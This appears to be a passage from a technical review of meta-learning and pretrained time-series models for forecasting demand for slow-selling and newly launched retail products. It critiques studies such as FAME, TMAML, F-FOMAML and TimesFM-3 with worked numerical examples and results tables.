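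In *FAME*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a router for a Chinese vending machine operator, using data from more than 5,000 machines and 60 million transactions. The router chooses forecasting methods for each series based on features that include the share of zeros, the average demand interval (ADI), the number of days since the last sale, product category, price band and location. It runs at most two methods per series, and 1.92 on average.

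FAME replaces the single label with a soft target, which shares out the credit according to each method's held-out error ℓ:

target for method i = exp(−ℓᵢ ÷ τ) ÷ sum of exp(−ℓⱼ ÷ τ) over all methods

If three methods have errors of 0.90, 0.91 and 1.40, and τ, which controls how evenly the credit is spread, is 0.1, their targets are 0.52, 0.47 and less than 0.01. The first two methods get similar targets because their errors are nearly equal. The team also tried training the router with the limit of two methods built in, but noise in the held-out errors made its choices less stable.

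The router's mean squared error was 12.4% lower than that of LightGBM, the best single method. This is a large gain by the standards of Ma and Fildes, but overall squared error usually depends most on the best sellers. Vending machines also carry a small range of products, and their sales records are unusually clean because the system can mark stock-outs and machine failures, which most retail data do not identify. The published savings on stock come from a simulation on past data.

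*Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of Intermittent Demand* (2023) describes training the combination weights with a loss based on inventory cost instead of forecast error. It also notes that there has been little research on combining forecasts for intermittent demand.

### Can ten sales describe a product?

A meta-learner's performance depends on its features, most of which are statistics of the product's own sales. The 42 features in FFORMA suit the longer, faster-moving series of the M4 competition. *FRANS* notes that some of these features cannot be computed on short series, and Li, Li and Kang add that others cannot be estimated reliably.

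Of FFORMA's features, the seasonal ones fail most clearly on low-volume products. FFORMA measures weekly patterns partly through autocorrelation, the correlation between a series and its own earlier values. If a product sells 0.1 units a day and its Saturday sales are 20% above average, the true correlation between its sales on days a week apart is 0.0007. An estimate from 100 days has a standard error of about 0.1, so the feature is almost entirely noise. For a product that sells 100 units a day with the same pattern, the correlation is 0.4, and 100 days are enough to detect it.

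The features designed for intermittent series hold up unevenly. Here is what 100 days of history give for a product that steadily sells 0.1 units a day at random:

- **Share of zeros.** The true value is 90.5%, and the estimate is usually within three percentage points, which is good enough to tell this product from one that sells daily.
- **ADI.** This is the same information on a different scale. The true value is 10.5 days, but estimates between 8 and 15 are common.
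- **Recent share of sales.** The M5 version of this feature compares the last tenth of the history with the whole. It should be about 0.1, but 37% of the time the last ten days contain no sale and it is zero, exactly as for a product that has stopped selling.
- **Zeros at the end.** The average run is 9.5 days, with a standard deviation of ten.

Li and colleagues found that the length of the run of zeros at the end of a series was the most useful feature on both the M5 and spare-parts data. On the M5 series, ADI and the recent share of sales came next. Adding the other six features in order of importance made the forecasts worse, so a meta-learner for slow products may need very few inputs. But the run of zeros is hard to interpret without the product's sales rate, which is uncertain when the record is short. A run of 60 days without a sale happens by chance 0.2% of the time for a product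 that sells 0.1 units a day, and 30% of the time for one that sells once every 50 days.

These features are far more reliable for products with the longest M5 histories than they would be for most slow products. For a product that sells 0.1 units a day over 1,900 days, the recent share is typically between 0.08 and 0.12, so a real decline in demand would show up. A product launched three months ago has too little sales history to reveal such a decline.

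Li and colleagues recommend using the gaps between forecasts as inputs for series with few sales, partly because this avoids the need for a separate set of features. But the forecasts come from the same sales record, so noise in that record also affects the gaps. For example, the gap between the TSB and naive forecasts mostly depends on whether the product sold yesterday. Suppose TSB forecasts 0.12 units a day for the slow product. The naive method forecasts yesterday's sales, so the scaled gap is 1.4 if nothing sold and 77 if one unit sold.

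A forecaster can avoid the problem by learning weights for groups of products instead of single products. The groups can be based on traits that don't depend on the sales record, such as category, price band and store, several of which are among FAME's features. One set of weights for all the slow products in a department can be learned from thousands of held-out sales. Grouping may lose some accuracy. In the grocery results, weights that varied by product beat one set of weights for all products by 1%, on products that sold hundreds of times as often as vacuum-cleaner bags.

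## Learning to adapt to products with little history

Besides weighting existing forecasting methods, meta-learning can search for starting parameter values that a few sales records can turn into a good model of a new product. The usual technique is model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML. It applies to any model trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts each parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) tested it on image recognition, curve fitting and learning by trial and error in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, and later researchers applied it to retail.

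### Two nested updates

Each product is a task. The forecaster divides its records into a small adaptation set and a held-out set of later sales, then repeats two updates:

1. **Inner step.** For each product i, start from the shared parameters θ and adapt them to its few records: θᵢ = θ − α × (slope of Lᵢ at θ).
2. **Outer step.** Improve the shared start, using the errors of the adapted models on held-out sales: new θ = θ − β × (slope, with respect to θ, of the sum of Hᵢ(θᵢ) over all products).

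Lᵢ is the forecast error on product i's adaptation set, and Hᵢ is the error on its held-out set. The step sizes α and β control the size of each update. To forecast a new product, the forecaster runs only the inner step.

Suppose the model is a single number θ, the daily sales rate, and its shared starting value is 0.10. The average rate in one product's adaptation set is 0.02. Apart from a constant due to random variation, the average loss is ½(θ − 0.02)². Its slope at 0.10 is 0.08, so one gradient step with step size 0.3 lowers the rate by 0.024, to 0.076.

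If the product sells 0.04 units a day in the held-out period, the adapted rate is 0.036 too high. Lowering the starting rate by 0.010 would lower the adapted rate by only 0.007, so the slope for the outer step is 0.7 × 0.036, or 0.025. With β at 0.1, the starting rate falls from 0.100 to 0.0975. First-order MAML, a version common in retail work that needs less computation, leaves out the factor of 0.7 and moves the starting rate to 0.0964.

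Over many products, the starting value settles at the group's average sales rate, the same number that ordinary training of a global model with one constant would reach. The two methods can give different starting points only in richer models, where products vary in how they respond to prices, seasons or recent sales.

### A weight that ignores the length of the record

The adapted rate of 0.076 is 70% of the shared start plus 30% of the product's own rate. Adaptation therefore shrinks the product's rate toward the shared start, but the step size sets the weight, regardless of the amount of evidence. One sale in 50 days and ten sales in 500 days both give 0.076, whereas the gamma-Poisson estimates would be 0.043 and 0.023.

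The table shows the expected squared error of the estimated daily rate, in thousandths, for the gamma-distributed group in the earlier examples. Each estimate starts at the group's mean.

| Days of history | Product's own rate | One step of size 0.3 | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.00 | 3.35 | 3.33 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 2.63 | 1.43 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 2.54 | 0.83 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 2.47 | 0.24 |

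One step of 0.3 is nearly ideal for a product with ten days of sales, but with 50 days it is worse than ignoring the other products. Each step closes 30% of the remaining gap to the product's own sales rate, so after ten steps that rate has 97% of the weight.

*Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant, Finn and colleagues, 2018) proved the general version of this link. In a linear model with squared error, taking a fixed number of gradient steps from a starting point gives exactly the same estimate as a Bayesian model with a normal prior centred on that point. The step size, the number of steps and the inputs determine how strongly the prior pulls the estimate towards the starting point. For neural networks, the match is only approximate.

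Finn and colleagues define the regression loss as a sum over records, not an average, so the weight on the product's own rate is the step size times the number of days. A step size of 1/70 reproduces the pooled estimate at 50 days. At 100 days it gives a weight of 1.43, which pushes the estimate past the product's own rate and, in this example, below zero. The step size therefore suits only the history length it was tuned for, but a retailer's products have histories of different lengths.

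Global models also adapt through their inputs. The regression on 28-day windows gives different forecasts to products with different recent totals, without changing a parameter. Iyer and Dabbeeru recommend a network of this kind for existing items that it has not trained on, until the retailer retrains its models. They also tried using it for every series with less than 26 weeks of history, but this only matched a plain average of the network and boosted trees on eight data sets and did worse on the ninth. A gradient step is therefore useful only if it improves on forecasts that already use a product's recent sales, price and attributes as inputs.

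### Whole categories on Taobao

*Relation-aware Meta-learning for E-commerce Market Segment Demand Prediction with Limited Records* (Shi, Yao and colleagues, 2020) presents RMLDP, a method built for Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. It treats each market segment, such as all sweaters or all orange juice, as a separate task. The underlying network takes 30 days of recent records and 30 days from a year earlier, and forecasts, several weeks in advance, the segment's total demand over a period such as a month.

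RMLDP gives each segment its own starting point. It describes the segment by its sales patterns and by its place in a graph that links segments customers often buy together, such as sweaters and skirts. A small network turns this description into one multiplier for each shared parameter, and the inner step starts from the multiplied values.

The data came from two Taobao platforms. Juhuasuan had more than 4,000 segments over 800 days, and Tiantiantemai had more than 6,000 over 189 days. Shi and colleagues trained on the 70% of segments with the most purchase records and used the rest for validation and testing. For privacy reasons they published only rescaled record counts, so the number of purchases behind each test segment is unknown. The table shows their percentage errors averaged over nine product categories on each platform.

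| Method | Juhuasuan | Tiantiantemai |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 26.8 | 30.5 |
| The network, trained on all segments | 26.8 | 30.6 |
| The same, with further training on each segment | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| The same network, trained with MAML | 25.8 | 29.6 |
| RMLDP | 25.0 | 28.7 |

This is a reasonable test of adaptation against a global model, because the baselines had the same features and also trained on the test segments' early records. Extra training on each segment gained about 0.6 points, MAML's starting point added another 0.4, and customised starting points added 0.8 to 0.9. The co-purchase graph added only about 0.3 points, and the boosted trees, which didn't have the graph, might have gained as much from it.

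The segments had few records by Taobao's standards, but they sold much more than a slow product in a store. For a product that sells three units a month at random, even a forecaster who knew the true rate would miss by 45% of average sales, so errors of 25–29% are possible only at considerably higher volumes.

Shi and colleagues also ran a live test in which segments with higher forecasts got more display space. Weekly orders rose 3%, from 91,980 to 94,780, with about the same number of page views. The comparison forecast averaged last year's sales and last month's and had an error above 80%, so the test shows the value of a decent forecast but provides little evidence about meta-learning.

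### Promotions on JD.com and in vending machines

Promotions are scarce even for products with long histories. In *F-FOMAML*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treat each product in each location as a task and forecast its demand at a promotional price from its demand at the regular price. Each task has only five observations for adaptation, so the method adds proxy data, which are sales of similar products in ordinary periods. A graph neural network, which passes information between linked items, finds the similar products. On JD.com, the links join products of the same brand. The proxy data determine how much to scale and shift each input before the model forecasts demand.

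Choosing proxy data, like choosing a product group, involves a compromise between too little data and too many dissimilar products. When Xu and colleagues increased the number of proxy examples, the error first rose and then fell.

Their public data cover March 2018 on the Chinese online retailer JD.com, with 9,167 products in 63 regions. They trained on one 15-day period and tested on the next. These are the results for methods that all received the graph features:

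| Method | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.763 | 0.414 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 1.207 | 0.294 |
| MAML | 1.038 | 0.465 |
| MUMOMAML, a MAML variant | 0.758 | 0.375 |
| F-FOMAML | 0.609 | 0.371 |

Xu and colleagues report a 1.04% improvement in absolute error for F-FOMAML over MUMOMAML, but the recurrent network's absolute error was 21% lower than F-FOMAML's. F-FOMAML had the lowest squared error, 20% below linear regression's, while plain MAML did worse than linear regression. The full results also contain probable copying mistakes, which make the ranking hard to trust. A neural network has identical scores on all three measures with and without the graph features, and a boosted-tree row repeats all three scores of a random-forest row that uses different features.

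The second data set, from a vending-machine company, covered 246 products in 1,715 machines over about 40 days, with one price change halfway through. F-FOMAML had an absolute error of 0.153, which is 25% below the 0.204 of an ordinary neural network and 29% below the 0.214 of MAML, although the published figure is 26.24%. Neither the ordinary network nor MAML had proxy data, so we can't tell from this test how much of F-FOMAML's improvement came from the extra information and how much from adaptation. MAML's error was 5% higher than the ordinary network's.

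All of these products had some sales history, because the method needs a record of sales at the regular price. Xu and colleagues do not report how often the products sold. The JD.com data could not have included many periods without sales, because they report percentage errors, around 20% for the best methods, and a percentage error is undefined when nothing sells.

### Simulated launches

*TMAML* (Janssens, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) tests the case closest to a new retail product. It applies first-order MAML to the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) and treats each sales series as a task. The method forecasts 28 days ahead for products with zero, one, two or three earlier 28-day windows of sales. With three windows, the inner step trains the network to forecast the third from the first two, and the outer step then scores the network's forecast of a fourth.

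The experiments used Favorita sales from a single store and M5 sales of each product, summed across the California stores. Each data set supplied 50 series for training, 500 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The inputs included calendar information, prices for M5, promotions for Favorita, and a few attributes such as department, category and product family.

This is the only one of the three studies that compares meta-learning with a global model of the same design, given the same attributes and training windows. The global model, a TFT trained in the ordinary way, got the same ten adaptation steps on each test product as the meta-learned one. The simple baseline took quantiles from the product's own earlier sales or, at launch, from the sales of all training products. The accuracy measure is the average pinball loss over nine quantiles, divided by each product's sales.

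| Earlier sales | Favorita: TMAML against ordinary TFT | Favorita: against simple baseline | M5: against ordinary TFT | M5: against simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | better | tie | better | 7.4% better |
| 28 days | better | worse | tie | tie |
| 56 days | better | worse | better | tie |
| 84 days | better | worse | better | 1.3% better |

On Favorita, TMAML's loss was 25–41% below the ordinary TFT's, but the gain was already there at launch, when the inner step has no sales to use and the method skips it. The two networks then have the same design, data and loss, so the difference must come from how they were trained. TMAML's learning rate on Favorita was a tenth of the ordinary TFT's, its batches were smaller, and each batch drew on different products. These settings, rather than meta-learning, probably explain part of the gain at the other history lengths too.

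With 28 days of sales, both networks on Favorita forecast less accurately than a list of the product's own past sales. The logarithmic scale may have contributed. The Favorita network received sales as logarithms, with zero replaced by 0.00000001. One unit becomes 0, ten units become 2.3, and a day without sales becomes −18.4, so training concentrates on separating days without sales from days with sales and gives little weight to the number of units sold.

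A training set of 50 series is also far smaller than a retailer's. Janssens and colleagues chose that size to imitate a shortage of data, but a retailer launching one product usually has thousands of others to learn from, and a global model improves when trained on them. The test therefore favours methods designed for scarce data.

They also measured calibration, or how often sales stayed at or below each quantile. TMAML was better calibrated than the simple baseline on both retail data sets once products had some sales. This measure is misleading for slow sellers. For a product that sells 0.1 units a day, all nine true quantiles are zero, and sales are zero on 90.5% of days, so even a perfect forecast would miss the target shares by 40 percentage points on average. The accuracy score can also fail for such products, because it divides by sales in the test month, and about 6% of them sell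 nothing in 28 days.

Janssens and colleagues ran this test on established products whose histories they had cut off, and they didn't select the products for low volume. They note that real launches may behave differently. Sales of new fashion items, for example, typically peak after a week and then fall, a pattern that a truncated history of an old product doesn't contain.

### Before the first sale

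The inner step has no data for a product with no sales, so the product's parameters stay at their shared starting values. Forecasts for two unsold products can therefore differ only through inputs known before launch, such as brand, category, price, pack size and launch date. A global model can use these inputs directly. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Fashion Retail*, took this approach for new items at the Indian fashion retailer Myntra, using boosted trees and neural networks.

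In the gamma-distributed group, a forecaster who knows only the group's mean can estimate a new product's daily rate with an expected squared error of 0.005. If brand, price and size explain half of the variation between products, using them reduces the error to 0.0025. Without these attributes, the forecaster would need 20 days of sales to reach the same accuracy. After 100 days on sale, the attributes reduce the error by only 14%, because most of the information by then comes from the product's own sales.

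A simpler approach averages the sales of similar past launches, and the public test of it uses fashion data. In *Well Googled is Half Done*, Skenderi, Joppi and colleagues (2021) published data on 5,577 products from Nunalie, an Italian fast-fashion chain with 100 shops. The records are unusually clean because the company neither discounted nor restocked the products in their first six weeks, and none sold out. They trained on the 5,080 older products and forecast six weeks of sales for the 497 newest.

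| Method | Information about the new product | Absolute error, % of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | attributes and photo | 64.1 |
| Transformer network | attributes | 62.6 |
| Average of 11 most similar products | photo | 62.2 |
| Average of 11 most similar products | attributes | 59.8 |
| Transformer network | attributes and photo | 56.7 |
| Transformer network | photo | 56.4 |
| Transformer network | attributes, photo and Google searches | 55.2 |

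The attributes were category, colour and fabric, and the networks and trees also had the release date. Given attributes alone, a transformer did worse than averaging 11 similar products, which is close to what a fashion buyer does by hand. It did better than this average once it also had the photo or Google search data for the product's category, colour and fabric. With attributes and search data but no photo, its error was 56.8%, and adding search data to the attributes and photo reduced the error by 1.5 points. Avogaro, Capogrosso and colleagues (2025), in *New Fashion Products Performance Forecasting*, list later results on the same data, the best of which has an error of 52.3%. They conclude that models using only photos and attributes outperform those using outside data, but the two best methods in their comparison use Google searches.

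The published errors imply that each product sold about 55 units a week across the chain, and an error of half of sales is large at that volume. If all 100 shops stocked an item, each would sell about one every two weeks, so the products were low-volume in each shop, but nobody scored the forecasts by shop. Photos may also matter less outside fashion. A new size of vacuum-cleaner bag probably has a close predecessor whose sales are the best guide, and a repackaged product has an exact predecessor.

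*TopoPrimer* (2026) reports a bigger gain at launch from giving a transformer information about where a new item sits among existing ones. This cut the mean absolute error by 27%, from 1.887 to 1.375. The plain transformer received 52 weeks of zeros and could not relate the item to others, so ordinary product attributes might have closed much of the gap. After three weeks of sales, the plain transformer's error had fallen to 1.535.

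A single expected rate is a poor basis for a first order because demand for a new product is so uncertain. In the gamma-distributed group, expected sales of an unsold product over 30 days are three units. If the store knew that this was the true rate, the 95% quantile would be six units, but because the rate is uncertain, the quantile is eight. *Cold-Start Forecasting of New Product Life-Cycles via Conditional Diffusion Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that forecasts the whole range of possible sales paths from a product's attributes and similar past launches, then updates the forecast as sales arrive, without retraining. The method beat several established ones on Intel processors and on the popularity of language-model repositories, but the paper does not test it on retail products.

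## Forecasting with models pretrained on other data

MAML adapts a model to a new product in a few steps, but the retailer first has to train that model on its other products. A pretrained forecasting model, also called a time-series foundation model, doesn't need this training because its developers have already trained one large network on series from many fields. The retailer gives the network a product's sales history and gets a forecast back. Forecasters call this zero-shot forecasting because the network has never trained on that product's series. It could suit products with only ten recorded sales, provided that what the network learned from data such as web traffic or electricity use also applies to sales of products like vacuum-cleaner bags.

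### From a sales history to nine quantiles

Google released TimesFM-3, a network with 330 million parameters, in August 2026. Its developers trained it on more than a trillion data points, including Wikipedia page views, Google search trends, public forecasting data and artificial series. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula*, describe how it turns a history into a forecast:

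1. It rescales the history to a standard level and spread, so that large and small series look alike.
2. It cuts the history into patches of 32 consecutive values and converts each patch into a list of 1,280 numbers.
3. It passes the lists through 20 layers. In each layer, attention, the operation that defines a transformer, updates a patch's list with a weighted mix of the lists from earlier patches. The weights depend on what the patches contain.
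4. It outputs nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, for each of up to 64 future periods at once.
5. It converts the quantiles back to the original scale.

The point forecast is the median. A product with 100 days of history fills three patches and a small part of a fourth. If it sells 0.1 units a day, each full patch contains about three sales.

TimesFM-3's output format is a poor fit for slow sellers. A store that wants to meet demand on 95% of days needs the 95% quantile, which TimesFM-3 does not provide. For the product that sells 0.1 units a day, even a perfect daily forecast would be all zeros, because all nine true quantiles are zero. Forecasting 30-day totals avoids this, since their true quantiles run from one unit to five, but 100 days of history contain only three such totals. Google also licenses the TimesFM-3 weights for non-commercial use only, which restricts retailers.

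### How a fixed network adapts

Researchers describe a pretrained model as a form of meta-learning, even though its parameters stay the same for every product. *Meta-learning framework with applications to zero-shot time-series forecasting* (Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues, 2020) makes this argument by defining meta-learning as two loops. The inner loop turns one series' history into parameters for that series, and the outer loop improves the inner loop by checking its forecasts on many series. Exponential smoothing has only an inner loop, because a person wrote the rule that turns a history into a level, whereas a meta-learner learns its rule in training.

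The inner loop does not have to be a gradient step. Oreshkin and colleagues show this for N-BEATS, the network that the M5 runner-up used for total sales. It consists of a chain of blocks, and each block outputs part of the forecast and an estimate of its own input. The network subtracts that estimate from the input, passes the remainder to the next block and finally adds up the partial forecasts. If x is the history and μ is everything subtracted so far, each block makes this update:

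new μ = old μ + block's estimate of (x − old μ)

This has the same form as MAML's inner step, with μ as the series-specific parameters. The learned weights inside the blocks determine the size and direction of the update and stay fixed after training.

Oreshkin and colleagues tested transfer by training N-BEATS on the M4 data and applying it to other collections, one series at a time. On the tourism data its percentage error was 18.82, compared with 18.52 for the same network trained on tourism series and 19.35 for the best earlier method. On the M3 data its error was 12.44, compared with 12.37 when trained on M3 and 12.71 for the best earlier method. Transfer does not work for every network, as DeepAR's error on the tourism data rose from 19.27 to 24.79 when they trained it on M4 instead of tourism series.

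They also built versions in which all blocks share one set of weights, so adding a block adds an update but no parameters. Using many blocks instead of one cut the tourism error from 20.40 to 18.82 and the M3 error from 12.60 to 12.44. This supports their interpretation of the blocks as adaptation steps. The proof does not cover transformers such as TimesFM-3, which have a different structure, although their attention weights also depend on the history.

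Under this broad definition, any global model that takes past sales as inputs is a meta-learner. The regression on 28-day windows, for example, also has fixed weights and gives each product its own pooled estimate. A pretrained model differs in that its training series come from other data.

### What carries over from unrelated series

The 28-day regression shrinks a product's sales rate toward the average of the retailer's own group. A model trained on page views and electricity use has no such group. Suppose that its training series average 10 units a day and vary widely, so that a gamma distribution fitted to their rates has a shape of 0.1 and a rate parameter of 0.01 days. For a product with one sale in 50 days, the estimate with this prior is 1.1 ÷ 50.01, or 0.022 units a day. The prior is so vague that the estimate stays close to the product's own rate of 0.020, whereas pooling with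 the retailer's group gives 0.043.

Rescaling weakens the prior further. After step 1 the network's input no longer includes how many units each sale involved, so it cannot learn that most products in this department sell about 0.1 units a day.

The network has dates only if the forecaster supplies them, and zero-shot tests usually provide only past values. The network then has to find the Saturday pattern in the product's own record, and ten sales in 100 days are too few to show one. Pretraining on other series with weekly cycles doesn't help much if the input doesn't show which days are Saturdays.

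Pretrained models can forecast regular patterns when the history shows them clearly. Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026), in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, tested six pretrained models on recent data, including Poland's hourly electricity use. Three of the models had errors of just under 4% for the next 12 hours, against 14% for ARIMA, though the ARIMA model had a fixed form and no daily cycle. For the next day's price of a stock-index fund, which past prices do little to predict, the models matched a simple rule based on the last price. Daily sales of a slow-selling product are closer to the fund's price than to electricity use in how well past values predict them.

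Pretraining also helps with short records of regular series. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated nine kinds of series with 24 to 200 observations. At its worst, TimesFM-3 had 1.31 times the error of the best method, compared with 2.22 times for automatic ARIMA. ARIMA did worst on seasonal series with only two cycles of history, too few for it to estimate the seasonal pattern. But repeating the last season's values, which needs no estimation, beat TimesFM-3 on those series at every length.

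### Adding the retailer's other products

A forecaster can give a pretrained model information about the retailer's other products in its input or through further training.

TimesFM-3 can take several series at once, such as a product's sales and the total for its department, because its layers alternate between attention along time and attention across series. In the earlier example of 1,000 slow products, the total shows the Saturday uplift clearly, although no single product's sales do. Amazon's Chronos-2 also accepts several series at once. In-context fine-tuning places the histories of related series in the input as examples and does not change the model's parameters during forecasting.

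Adding relevant information to a model's input does not guarantee a better forecast. When Ebrahim and colleagues gave TimesFM-3 the month of the year for simulated monthly series with a seasonal pattern, its error rose in seven of eight cases, for example from 1.124 to 1.194.

The alternative is fine-tuning, which continues training the model on the retailer's own sales. The retailer can update the whole network, or freeze it and train only a small new output layer, called a head. The result is a global model whose training started from pretrained weights. The retailer then has to train and update a model, which zero-shot forecasting was meant to avoid.

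### A simulation of intermittent demand

One of the nine simulated processes imitated intermittent demand, with a 30% chance of a sale in each period and an average sale of five units. Ebrahim and colleagues generated 200 series at each of four lengths and forecast 12 periods ahead. Their simplest benchmark used the mean of the history as its point forecast and the deciles as its quantile forecast. They divided pinball loss by the average change from one period to the next. The table gives the range of average scores over the four lengths, and lower is better in both columns.

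| Forecast | RMSSE | Pinball loss, nine quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.785–0.825 | not applicable |
| Mean and deciles of the history | 0.692–0.744 | 0.282–0.314 |
| Syntetos–Boylan approximation | 0.694–0.763 | not applicable |
| TimesFM-3, median as point forecast | 0.774–0.806 | 0.288–0.325 |
| TimesFM-3, average of its nine quantiles | 0.694–0.760 | 0.288–0.325 |
| Chronos-2, median as point forecast | 0.776–0.808 | 0.290–0.323 |

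TimesFM-3 had a slightly higher pinball loss than the list of past sales at every length. Ebrahim and colleagues also compared it with iETS, the local model that smooths the chance and size of a sale, and iETS had a lower loss every time (0.283–0.306). All five pretrained models in the study behaved much like the distribution of the product's own past sales, which is what a very vague prior would produce.

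TimesFM-3's results depended on which output was used as the point forecast. It had lower absolute error than every method designed for intermittent demand, but forecasting zero did better, because zero minimizes absolute error when most periods have no sales. TimesFM-3's median forecasts were far too low and would have led to persistent stock-outs. Averaging its nine quantiles removed almost all of the bias and brought the squared error level with Croston-type methods. Averaging works when sales occur in 30% of periods, because the upper quantiles are then positive. For a product that sells on one day in ten, all nine quantiles should be zero, so their average should be too.

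The quantiles were also out of order in 32–46% of the forecast periods, with a higher quantile below a lower one, and the researchers had to sort them.

The simulation was the least favorable case for a pretrained model. Sales were independent from one period to the next, with no weekly cycle, trend or response to price, so the history already contained all the useful information. The series shared the same average rate, but the models could not use this because each received one series at a time. The result therefore shows that pretraining adds nothing when sales have no pattern over time. Real retail sales have at least a weekly pattern and some calendar effects.

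### Which days will have a sale?

In *When, Not How Much*, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) tested 12 pretrained models on real data, including M5 and Favorita. They used each model to forecast the next 64 days and then ranked those days by the forecast. A good ranking puts the days with sales at the top, regardless of how much was sold.

Schoess and von Wangenheim's main measure was average precision. For each day that had a sale, they calculated the share of days ranked at or above it that had sales, then averaged those shares. If only the first- and third-ranked days had sales, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. They rescaled this so that a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. They compared the models with a simple reference, usually the product's average sales on each day of the week. Croston's method and TSB would score exactly 0 because they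 forecast the same number for every day.

| Data | Share of zeros | Simple reference | Best pretrained forecast | Best trained head | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorita, products by store | 46% | 0.103 | 0.125 | 0.194 | 0.196 |
| M5, products by store | 64% | 0.043 | 0.056 | 0.076 | 0.064 |
| Web page views | 66% | 0.015 | 0.022 | 0.073 | 0.177 |
| New York taxi pickups, hourly | 74% | 0.185 | 0.216 | 0.235 | 0.224 |
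| Amazon purchases by customer | 88% | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.009 |

The largest gain of any pretrained point forecast over the reference was 0.031, on the taxi data. On M5 it was 0.013, and the median of the 12 models scored below the reference. Both gains are also biased upward, because each comes from the best of 12 models, picked after seeing the results.

Part of the trouble is that the forecast is a median. A product that sells on 20% of weekdays and 45% of Saturdays has a median of zero every day, because the chance of a sale is always below 50%. The median is zero whether that chance is 1% or 49%, so it hides the Saturday pattern even if the network has learned it. If each sale is one unit, the mean is 0.20 on weekdays and 0.45 on Saturdays, so it shows the pattern.

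Seven of the 12 models output a median. Outside the Amazon data, their forecasts stayed close to zero for all 64 periods in 11–54% of the test windows, even though every window contained a sale. Averaging the quantiles instead improved the ranking for most of the seven and raised the largest gain from 0.031 to 0.057. But the five models that output a mean or a similar number gained no more than the others, so the median cannot be the whole explanation.

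Schoess and von Wangenheim then froze six of the networks and trained a linear head on each to predict whether a sale would occur on each day. The heads ranked days better than the networks' own forecasts in 29 of 30 comparisons. On the daily data sets, the heads were trained on 90% of the series and tested on other series, so each head learned from the sales of other products at the same retailer. The gains therefore support learning across a retailer's products at least as much as they support pretraining.

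Two controls help to separate these effects. The first was LightGBM, trained on the same sales histories without any pretrained network. It did slightly better than the best head on Favorita and slightly worse on M5. The second control replaced the networks' pretrained weights with random ones, which made the heads worse for five of the six networks. On M5, the head on Chronos-2 scored 0.076 with pretrained weights and 0.015 with random ones. For the sixth network, Timer, random weights did better than pretrained ones on both retail data sets. Pretraining therefore usually produced useful inputs for a head, but a retailer willing to train a model could get much of the benefit from boosted trees.

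The differences are small in practical terms. Suppose a forecaster tries to pick the eight days out of 64 when an M5 product is most likely to sell. On average, eight random days include 2.87 with a sale. Picks based on the simple reference include 3.18, those from the best pretrained forecast 3.16 and those from the best head 3.27. Perfect foresight would give 7.37.

On the Amazon data, where 88% of days have no purchases, none of the methods did much better than chance. These series record individual customers' purchases rather than product sales, but their sparsity is closest to that of a product selling 0.1 units a day. The test included M5 products with at least two sales in the previous year, but it scored only windows that had both days with sales and days without, which excluded windows with no sales.

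Ranking also ignores the overall level of the forecast, which matters most to a store ordering a month's stock. A model could rank days poorly and still estimate the monthly total well. The researchers also supplied one series at a time, without prices or promotions, so the test provides no evidence about models that take related products as inputs.

### Combining pretrained and retailer-trained models

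Pretrained models can also be combined with other models instead of being used alone. Yang, Cao and Liu (2025), in *Foundation Models for Demand Forecasting via Dual-Strategy Ensembling*, tried this on the M5 data. They combined different kinds of models and also trained separate models for the same groups of products that the M5 winner used. The table shows the competition's weighted RMSSE. Chronos is the predecessor of Chronos-2, TEMPO is another pretrained model, and PatchTST is a transformer that they trained only on M5.

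| Model | All 12 levels | Product and store |
|---|---|---|
| M5 winner (LightGBM) | 0.523 | 0.884 |
| Chronos | 2.436 | 0.945 |
| Chronos, separate models by group | 2.205 | 0.940 |
| TEMPO, separate models by group | 0.914 | 0.920 |
| DeepAR, separate models by group | 0.523 | 0.876 |
| PatchTST, separate models by group | 0.621 | 0.865 |
| LightGBM and PatchTST combined | 0.499 | 0.876 |
| PatchTST and DeepAR combined | 0.522 | 0.867 |

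The best combination overall contains no pretrained model. Yang and colleagues describe the pretrained models as fine-tuned on M5, yet at the product-store level Chronos did worse than the competition's exponential-smoothing benchmark, which scored 0.915. Chronos's errors were very large at higher levels of aggregation. For total sales it scored 3.19, against 0.43 for exponential smoothing.

The median is a likely cause here too. If 1,000 products each sell an average of 0.1 units a day, every median is zero, and so is their sum, although total sales average 100 units a day. Adding up medians understates the total for any collection of slow sellers, so a retailer that wants to add up product forecasts needs mean forecasts.

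Yang and colleagues also applied networks trained on M5 to three other sales data sets without further training. The squared error of Chronos was 5 to 61 times that of the same network trained on each data set. Gaps that large probably reflect problems in the transfer set-up as well as the value of local data. Grouped training improved the pretrained models in every test, but their errors without it were so large that the results give little support for using them on slow products.

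The most favourable retail result comes from Amazon. In *Anchored FLoE*, Chen, Wang and colleagues average two forecasts with roughly equal weights, one from Chronos-2 with frozen parameters and the other from a small Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) with 77,000 parameters. They call the TFT a "local specialist", but it is a global model in the usual sense because they train it on many of Amazon's products. Both models receive promotions, price changes and holidays as inputs.

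The system was tested on 5,000 products in ten national or regional markets, with forecasts up to 26 weeks ahead from 19 different months. Errors are percentages, weighted by sales.

| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Previous production model | 37.39% |
| Previous model with guardrails | 31.89% |
| TFT alone | 31.62% |
| Chronos-2 alone | 30.97% |
| Average of the two, with guardrails | 27.31% |

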